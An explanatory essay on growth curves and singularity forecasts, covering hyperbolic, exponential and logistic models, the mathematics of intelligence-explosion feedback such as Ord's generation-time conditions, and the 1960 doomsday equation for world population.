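# Is technological progress hyperbolic? Growth curves, clock-speed milestones and singularity forecasts

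## Growth curves and the meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future change, usually caused by artificial intelligence, after which progress is too fast or too strange for present models to describe. Some forecasters derive it from the claim that technology grows along a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply and would reach infinity at a finite date.

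One informal argument for hyperbolic progress is based on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, measured in hertz. Processors passed a megahertz (a million cycles per second) and later a gigahertz (a billion), and these milestones seemed to come at a rising pace. After the first gigahertz chips, speeds doubled, tripled and quadrupled, and a 10 GHz processor seemed inevitable, according to PC Gamer's *Intel explains why we don't have 10GHz processors by now*. Some people take growth like this as a sign that technology is advancing hyperbolically. Others reply that a trend can be very steep without containing a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Judging between them requires knowing which curve the numbers follow and what "singularity" means, since writers have used the word for at least five different things.

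### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity is its change per unit of time, divided by the quantity itself. A bank balance of $1,000 that gains $10 in a year grows at 1 percent a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For small rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten says that money growing at 1 percent doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3 percent doubles in about 23. He states Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computing, as a doubling every 18 months. That is a growth rate of about 60 percent a year, which over fifty years gives 33 doublings, or a roughly ten-billion-fold increase.

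Dividing by the current level matters for the clock-speed argument. A step from 1,000 to 2,000 megahertz adds a thousand times as many cycles per second as a step from 1 to 2, but if both steps take equally long, the growth rate is the same.

### Four curves from one starting value

Suppose four quantities start at 100 and initially grow by 10 percent a year. The linear one keeps adding 10 units a year. The exponential one keeps growing at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. The hyperbolic one equals 1,000/(10 − t) after t years. The logistic one starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, here 1,000.

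| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | no meaningful value | 506 |
| 50 | 600 | 14,841 | no meaningful value | 966 |

The linear quantity's growth rate falls to under 2 percent by year 50, because the same 10 units are a shrinking share of a growing total. The hyperbola's growth rate rises from 20 percent a year at year 5 to 100 percent at year 9 and 1,000 percent at year 9.9. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into ten years. Year 10 is the equation's finite-time singularity, the date at which its value goes to infinity. This is a property of the equation and does not imply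 that anything real becomes infinite.

Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is one kind. Another is double exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. Unlike hyperbolic growth, it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

On an ordinary plot, the linear quantity makes a straight line and the other three curve upward at first. The logistic curve later bends over into an S shape, so it is also called the S-curve. A logarithmic plot separates them better. Equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, and the slope at any date shows the growth rate at that date. An exponential therefore "unbends" into a straight line, in the words of the University of Maryland teaching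 page *What does exponential growth look like?* (2007). The linear quantity flattens out, the logistic curve runs nearly straight and then flattens, and the hyperbola still curves upward toward the vertical.

Growth that bends upward on a logarithmic plot is superexponential but not necessarily hyperbolic, since a double exponential bends upward too. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, also uses a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes and time measured in years remaining until the singularity, which makes a hyperbola a straight line and an exponential a curve. But drawing the time axis requires choosing a date for the singularity first, in practice by trying dates until the line fits best.

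Straight lines are also easier to fit. *Trying to fit exponential data* (Cook, 2025) explains that taking logarithms turns fitting an exponential into ordinary linear regression, which is a well-behaved problem. Extrapolation is less reliable because small errors in the growth rate compound. If the true growth rate in the table were 11 percent and the fitted rate were 10 percent, the forecast for year 50 would be too low by a factor of 1.65.

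Telling an exponential from a logistic curve early on is even harder. In year 5 of the table, their values are 165 and 162, a difference too small to detect in most historical data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that the exponential matching the early part of a logistic curve is 15 percent above it when the logistic reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling, and 100 percent above it when the logistic reaches half its ceiling. His example is cumulative US oil production, which an exponential fits well from 1859 to 1951.

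Modis concludes that every natural process that looks exponential is an S-curve whose ceiling is not yet visible. Cook agrees that nothing grows exponentially forever and calls the logistic curve the simplest way for growth to slow. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives a physical argument for such a limit, noting that even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. But he adds that growing knowledge may not require proportionally more resources, so limits on matter and energy would not obviously limit what people can find out.

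A forecaster can also know that a ceiling exists without knowing where it is. Modis forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 percent of the population to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years, and would grow further only after new infrastructure. Well over half of the world's people are online today.

### Why an exponential has no knee

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which made the term popular, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth begins almost unnoticed and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". A blog post with nearly the same title, *Singularity is near* (2005), objected that exponential curves do not have knees.

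The objection is correct, as simple arithmetic shows. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On an ordinary axis that just fits that value, the curve spends the first 6.7 years in the bottom tenth of the chart and climbs the other nine tenths in the last 3.3, so it seems to bend at around year 7. On a twenty-year chart, the axis runs to 1,048,576, and the curve stays in the bottom tenth until year 16.7 and looks flat at year 7. The apparent bend is always about 3.3 doublings from the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends, because any stretch of an exponential is an enlarged copy of every earlier stretch of the same length. A knee defined as the moment when the slope passes one unit per year would move if the units changed.

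A hyperbola runs to infinity at a fixed date, which stays the same when the vertical axis is stretched. A logistic curve also has a fixed date, its midpoint, when the yearly gain is largest. To justify a special date, a forecaster needs one of these curves or a reason from outside the curve.

Kurzweil has offered a reason of the latter kind. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential on an ordinary chart looks nearly vertical wherever the chart ends, so observers at any time in history would have seen a singularity just ahead. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere and answered with the history of the internet. When its precursor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three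 doublings went from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world. This seems a fair defense of the claim that exponential growth can have sudden consequences. But the threshold here is a social one, set by how many people there are to connect, and the growth rate need not change when the curve crosses it.

Kelly also criticized a chart on which Kurzweil had plotted milestones of evolution and technology with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kelly said that extending the chart's line to the present would place the singularity now. Kurzweil replied that this extension was invalid because a line can be extended only when time is on a linear scale.

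Korotayev reanalysed one of Kurzweil's milestone lists, which Modis had compiled, and found that the events fit a hyperbola almost perfectly, rather than the exponential Kurzweil believed they followed. The number of milestones per year is about 2.054 divided by the years remaining until 2029. Korotayev nonetheless reads that date as the point where the pace begins to slow. The fit may be poor evidence either way, because of how such lists are compiled. Anyone who picks about equally many events from each power of ten of years before the present (a few from the last billion years, a few from the last million, a few from the last thousand) will automatically produce a hyperbola with its singularity close to the date of compiling. Sandberg warns of the same bias more generally, noting that recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic, and that it is easy to select points that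 fit.

### What people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing without bound, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The word entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, an obituary in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which gives "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves wildly, and a hyperbola does not have one. It is unclear whether the technical term was deliberate. Modis thinks the word "appearance" suggests an illusion. The remark gives no growth law or date.

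In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The shape of the growth curve from this feedback loop depends on how much each round improves the machines and how long each round takes, but Good's argument leaves both open.

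For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the singularity was essentially a limit on prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded", because intelligences greater than ours would be shaping events. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that without superhuman intelligence there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity. If the singularity was not coming, he expected hardware performance curves to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work.

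Kurzweil's book defines the singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes this definition and calls it vaguer than the earlier usage. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said the metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". The web essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* objects that the word still suggests growth that goes to infinity at some date, which exponential growth never does.

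OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has stretched the term further. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve, which again means that it has no knee. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman announced in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk wrote much the same. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity", as quoted in Shivam's *AI singularity explained*.

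Shivam also gives figures that show how quickly releases would have to speed up to follow a literal hyperbola. The AI company Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73 days to the one after that. Each gap was about 0.4 times the previous one. If that ratio had held, infinitely many further models would have appeared within about 49 days. Instead, the gaps averaged roughly 60 days across 2026, so releases had become much more frequent but did not follow a hyperbola. Release dates are also a poor measure of capability because they are partly marketing decisions.

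Sandberg sorts the uses of the term into nine. The last column here follows from his definitions and the models he reviews.

| Sense | What it claims | Does it need a hyperbola? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or superexponential growth of technology | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | No, though strong feedback can give one |
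| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | No, though strong feedback can give one |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes to exist | No |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | No |
| Phase transition | A new form of organization takes over | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off, then brings a crisis | Not by definition, but leading models use a finite-time singularity |
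| Inflection point | Growth is logistic and passes its midpoint | No, it rules one out |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Yes, or another curve with a finite-time singularity |

Sandberg finds that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. Superintelligence could even arrive without any acceleration. If human ability stays at 100 on some scale while machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, machines match humans after 45 years and then surpass them, with linear progress throughout. Observers might still perceive a sudden leap if, as Sandberg suggests, people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

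Felten doubts that a literal singularity could occur, because doubling times would have to shrink to zero. In his post for Princeton CITP, he says that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed that claim in the comments, pointing out that world population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely, but thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose very much further.

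Sandberg compares hyperbolic growth models with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. Physicists take these infinities to show where a theory stops applying, and still use it elsewhere. Similarly, a hyperbolic model that did fit past growth could be accurate for centuries and fail only near its final date, when some factor it leaves out takes over.

Past growth data can count for or against the senses of "singularity" that describe an ongoing trend, such as accelerating change or an inflection point. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since both depend on something that has not happened yet. A record of clock speeds, whatever its shape, would do little to strengthen or weaken Good's argument or Vinge's.

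## What makes growth hyperbolic

The growth curve that a feedback loop like Good's produces depends largely on how strongly the level of a technology raises the speed of its further improvement. Economists usually describe this relation with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is called the returns to research. If r is 1, a technology that is twice as good gains twice as much per year. If r is 2, it gains four times as much, and if r is 0, it gains the same amount.

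### Three regimes and a date

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kAʳ⁻¹. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so the technology keeps improving but by a shrinking percentage. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and the curve is a hyperbola.

The date of the singularity follows from a short calculation. Call the growth rate g. Because g is proportional to Aʳ⁻¹, it grows (r − 1) times as fast as A does, in percentage terms. It follows that 1/g changes along a straight line:

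1/g = 1/g₀ − (r − 1)t

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If r is above 1, the line slopes down, and the growth rate becomes infinite when the line reaches zero, at

T = 1 / ((r − 1)g₀)

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the same date as A₀¹⁻ʳ / (k(r − 1)), where A₀ is the starting level. It also shows that anything growing at least as fast as the equation specifies must reach infinity by that date.

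Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.05 a year, so that the initial growth rate is 5 percent a year. If r is 2, the singularity falls in year 20. The first doubling takes 10 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If r is 1.1, the singularity falls in year 200. The first doubling takes 13.4 years, and each later one takes about 93 percent as long as the one before.

| r | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 100 | Singularity |
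|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.50 | 1.95 | 6 | none |
| 0.5 (quadratic) | 1.56 | 2.18 | 12 | none |
| 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.59 | 148 | none |
| 1.1 (hyperbolic) | 1.67 | 2.71 | 1,024 | year 200 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 2.00 | 20.00 | no meaningful value | year 20 |

The singularity date is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. In the example, an r of 1.01 would move the singularity to 2,000 years after the start, and an r of 1 would remove it. Yet after 19 years, the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 are only 5 percent apart, a gap that noisy data could easily hide.

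In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and chooses units in which both k and the starting level are 1, so the singularity falls at time n. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future but "never actually goes away".

### Where the exponent comes from

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord traces recent versions of the equation to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate some of each other's work. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which keeps r below 1 when the number of researchers is fixed.

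If AI systems do the research, making AI more efficient also lets the same chips run more researchers. This raises r to 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. Ord points out that A in this model is the efficiency of AI, so hyperbolic growth would be an explosion in the amount of AI labor. It would not by itself show that each system was becoming more intelligent.

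A change in who does the research could turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) presents a model in which the speed of progress depends on both the current level of AI and the ability of the engineers. While the engineers are human, their ability is constant and AI grows exponentially. Once AI is the better engineer, its level replaces the human constant, and r jumps from 1 to 2.

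Kendiukhov gives an example in which processor performance doubles every 18 months and AI starts at one hundredth of the human level. AI catches up after ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the initial gap would move the date by only about five years. But this apparent robustness depends on r actually becoming 2. Kendiukhov accepts that the growth law after the crossing cannot be inferred from the exponential trend before it, because any law can match the present rate with a suitable value of k.

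### Superexponential growth without a singularity

A power of A is a convenient choice, but the speed of progress could depend on A in some other way. In general, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of improvement at each level. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, meaning it adds up to a finite number, the curve has a finite-time singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f(A) must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth would stall. Jafari and colleagues use the same test and call it the Osgood integral.

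When r is 2, each doubling of A takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. If the speed of improvement is instead A log A, growth is double exponential, and the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date.

Multiplying A log A by log log A gives a triple exponential, which has no singularity either. But squaring the logarithm in A log A does produce a singularity, because the doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum.

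A double exponential has no singularity, but it can stay ahead of a hyperbola for almost the hyperbola's entire course. Moravec uses the form A(1 + log A), which allows growth to start from a level of 1. With an initial growth rate of 5 percent, as before, this curve reaches 5.6 in year 20, about 72,000 in year 50 and about 10⁶⁴ in year 100. The hyperbola with an r of 1.1 reaches only 1,024 by year 100, and it overtakes the double exponential only in the last instant before year 200.

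Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. Sandberg quotes a discussion with Moravec and Vinge in which Kurzweil compared knowledge to a computer network. He argued that doubling the users doubles the number of people served, while the value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. Kurzweil also found a singularity implausible, and Ord quotes him as saying that it is hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". But a double exponential also passes every finite limit if it continues for long enough, so this argument does not favor it.

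In an earlier model, Kurzweil obtained double exponential growth by assuming that knowledge speeds its own growth while the resources for computation grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asks why better knowledge would not also increase those resources. Any such feedback would restore the singularity.

Ord thinks A log A could arise if its two factors have different sources. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows. But growth could easily fall below this narrow range if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. Superexponential growth without a singularity is therefore a special case in continuous equations like these.

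### Faster computers as faster researchers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a concrete way for doubling times to shrink, which Ord simplifies as follows. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and if this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

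Solomonoff's own, more careful version starts when a machine with roughly human ability in computer science exists. It links the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, to the computing power that a dollar buys. The community grows as money buys more machines. Humans alone double computing power per dollar every four years, and doubling the size of the community halves that time. Combining the two equations gives a community that grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so r is close to 2 once the machines outnumber the people.

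The date depends on spending. Solomonoff calculated that the infinity would come after 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy, at the initial price, machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing offsets much of the cut.

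The model assumes that each doubling of computing power per dollar needs no more research than the last. Ord notes that Moore's law has in fact required growing amounts of labor and capital. Solomonoff did not take the model's infinity literally, but he expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much the assumption could be weakened before the singularity disappeared. In the first model, each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. This produces an ordinary Moore's law when people add knowledge at a steady pace, and a hyperbola when computers add it at a pace proportional to their own speed. Moravec called this model surely too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. The singularity remained when computing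 power grew only as the square of knowledge, but disappeared when computing power was proportional to knowledge. The 2003 equations with logarithms cover the boundary between these cases.

To see why the boundary lies there, suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce its successor, and a generation that is twice as fast takes half as long. If successive generations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and their sum grows without limit as generations are added. If the generations are 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast, the waits are 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and infinitely many of them add up to only about 3.3 years. The total can therefore be finite even if speed grows less than exponentially from one generation to the next.

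### Feedback in discrete steps

A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so each improvement immediately speeds up the next. But an AI system can help build its successor only after someone has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord compares this delay to the one between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 meters away. The sound grows louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. A continuous equation works well for steps this short, but one cycle of AI feedback may take months or years.

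If improvements in the earlier example with an r of 2 feed back only once a year, A gains 0.05A² each year. The continuous curve goes to infinity in year 20, when the stepwise one has reached only 9.6. The stepwise curve then passes 2,000 in year 25 and reaches a 66-digit number in year 30. This growth is extremely fast, but it has no singularity, because only finitely many steps precede any date and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any rule for the gain per step, however steep, as long as all steps take equally long.

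The time that one trip round the loop takes is the generation time. If it can change, a singularity becomes possible again. According to Ord's theorem, two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient:

- The generation times, added up over infinitely many trips, have a finite sum.
- The technology's level grows beyond every limit as the number of trips increases.

Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many trips fit before any date, so the level is still finite on that date. If the level has a limit, even infinitely many trips cannot take it to infinity. If both conditions hold, infinitely many trips fit into a finite time and carry the level past every finite value.

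A singularity requires both conditions, and greatly exceeding one does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2 to the power A. There is no singularity, despite the enormous gains, because the generation times have an infinite sum. If instead the nth generation time is 1 divided by n to the power 1.01, and the nth trip adds only 1/n to A, the gains shrink toward zero. But the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, so A goes to infinity at a finite date.

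The difference between generation time and doubling time is therefore important. In the yearly example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each step multiplies A by more than the last, but the generation time stays at one year, which is enough to prevent a singularity. A continuous equation has no generation time, so growth that speeds up through larger steps looks the same as growth that speeds up through quicker steps.

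*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit in a different model, where each improvement speeds up research only after a delay. Burtsev compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If the ratio of the two is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More computing power or more researchers can speed up this growth, but the effect can at most multiply by the ratio once per cycle. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a higher ratio. The analysis covers small departures from an existing trend, so it does not establish Ord's theorem, but cycle length is decisive in both.

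### A floor under the generation time

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology can take decades, and improving how a company trains its models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its research ability, so their improvement would probably level off unless the model itself also improved. Ord's view is a judgment about engineering, and the theorem does not depend on it. A singularity would require every necessary step in the loop to become almost instantaneous, including any physical manufacturing or experiments.

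If generation times stop falling, the shape of later growth depends on how much each generation adds. A fixed amount per generation gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising, as in the yearly example, growth stays superexponential.

Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible and describes the resulting explosion in four phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speeds and growth becomes superexponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as the technology approaches some ceiling, so the apparent exponential was the early part of an S-curve. A hyperbola could fit the superexponential phase well but would fail once the generation time stopped falling.

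The exponential phase could be very fast. Suppose each generation doubles A and halves the generation time, which starts at six months and cannot fall below one day. The first eight generations take just under a year and raise A by a factor of 256. After that, A doubles every day, growing about a thousandfold every ten days, until it nears a ceiling. Ord also warns that AI could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

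### What measured growth rates can settle

Growth can be superexponential without being hyperbolic, though someone who knew only the power-law equation might assume otherwise. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability, A, that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, A grows as e to the power 0.05t², with t in months. After a year it would be about 1,300 times its starting value, but it would not become infinite at any finite date.

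In a power-law hyperbola, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent don't fit this pattern, because their reciprocals are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, which would keep shrinking but never reach zero. A hyperbola that started with the same two growth rates would have reciprocals of 10, 5 and 0, which would put the singularity in the third month.

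A forecaster could instead try to measure r directly from how much the speed of progress rises when the level of the technology rises by 1 percent. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating r from records of computing power, energy use and benchmark scores. They would count it as evidence for a runaway process if r stayed above 1 while no resource limit was holding progress back.

Ord agrees that such a measurement is some evidence, but argues that it can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the growth law. Whether growth blows up depends on the speed of progress at every level up to infinity. A technology with an r of 2 today might soon hit a ceiling, and one with an r of 0.8 might reach a stage where progress speeds up. Similarly, a few generation times that shrink quickly do not show how far later ones can fall. The choice of measure can also change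 the curve's apparent shape.

Current speed is even weaker evidence. In Burtsev's model, extra computing power or staff can produce rapid progress even when the effects of each improvement fade, and a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev recommends comparing successive development cycles to see how much each improvement helps the next round and how quickly research gets harder. Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

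A measured r can still be useful for short forecasts. If r has been close to 2 for several doublings, it is reasonable to expect the next doubling to take about half as long as the last, unless there are signs of an approaching limit. Extrapolating through infinitely many doublings requires much stronger evidence.

### Infinite equations and finite technologies

A common objection to hyperbolic models is that nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg describes economists who formalized this objection by requiring that knowledge neither become infinite at a finite future date nor start from zero at a finite past date. Only exponential growth meets both conditions within the power-law equation, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg replies that there is no good reason to require such a simplified model to hold for all time.

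As Ord points out, exponential models need the same allowance when they describe the early part of an S-curve. The logistic growth equation adds a term that slows growth to the exponential one. This term is negligible at first and eventually dominates. A superexponential equation can have such a term too, and the equation without it would still describe the early growth well.

This matters in practice if the ceiling is high. Suppose a technology follows the example with an r of 2 until it reaches 500, and then begins to level off. The hyperbola is accurate for almost 20 years, during which the technology improves 500-fold. An exponential with the same initial growth rate would not reach 500 until year 124. Someone who rejected the hyperbola because it goes to infinity, and used the exponential instead, would predict the 500-fold improvement more than a century too late.

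The height of the ceiling is a separate question. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, any of which could stop an explosion far below the greatest possible intelligence. Jafari and colleagues convert limits on power, cooling and data transfer into a maximum speed of improvement. In their theorem, a fixed power supply rules out a singularity only if the progress made with each unit of computation also rises no faster than about in proportion to capability. Otherwise, a more capable system could use the same power so much more productively that the equations still go to infinity.

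Some measures can become infinite without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures, which is infinite if the system never fails. Such a singularity would mean that the system is perfectly reliable on the tasks in question, but it would still have room to improve elsewhere.

A forecaster who defends a hyperbola as an approximation must also claim less for its final date. If the equation must fail before that date, it cannot by itself show when it will fail or what will happen instead. Kendiukhov argues that the date can still help to predict an important shift in the growth trend, and, like Sandberg, quotes the researchers Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". But that change may be a slowdown, as it was for world population, which fitted a hyperbola until about 1970, when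 its growth fell below the curve.

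## World population and output as evidence for a hyperbola

One of the best-known hyperbolic forecasts concerned world population, and its date has already passed. In 1960, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* that predicted the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The article's title called that date "doomsday".

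### The 1960 equation

The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The curve that came closest to the estimates was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population roughly doubles whenever the time left until the singularity halves. This is the hyperbola that the general growth equation gives when r is about 2.

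The engineers tried such a curve because people can communicate and cooperate. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and they follow a logistic curve. The engineers compared humanity to a single player in a game against nature and suggested that a larger population might be a stronger player. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and used the data to estimate how steeply. They did not explain how cooperation would speed up growth.

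The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, but the fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, points out that the engineers did not expect an infinite population. The equation implied that a growth pattern many centuries old was about to end. The engineers proposed reducing the average family to just over two children.

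| Date | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual ÷ equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.08 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 1.06 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6.0 | 0.87 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | 0.29 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 | – |

The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), which used them to test a theory of hyperbolic growth. The figure for 2000 is the United Nations estimate for October 1999, cited in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The 2020 figure comes from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025).

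Population growth fell below the rate the equation required about two decades before the population itself fell below the curve. In the equation, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it had to rise from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette, and Kremer's figures show an average of 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. Growth was therefore too slow from some point in the 1970s, but the population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s because it was already larger than the equation predicted when the 1970s began.

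Meanwhile, the forecast seemed to be doing well. The follow-up articles in *Science* that Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* include "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. By 1987, the population growth rate had been falling for well over a decade. On the predicted doomsday, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and its population was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

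### More people, more ideas

Kremer proposed a mechanism that could have produced the hyperbola. An invention costs the same to make no matter how many people use it, and one person's use does not prevent another's. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

The second half of the mechanism comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it reaches the limit of the food supply. Better technology then increases the population but leaves each person about as poor as before. More people have more ideas, which raise the limit and allow the population to grow further.

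Suppose total output is Apᵅ, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Doubling the population less than doubles output, because land is fixed. Income per person is A/p¹⁻ᵅ. If income always returns to the subsistence level, p¹⁻ᵅ must rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, technology that improves by 1 percent a year lets population grow by 3 percent a year.

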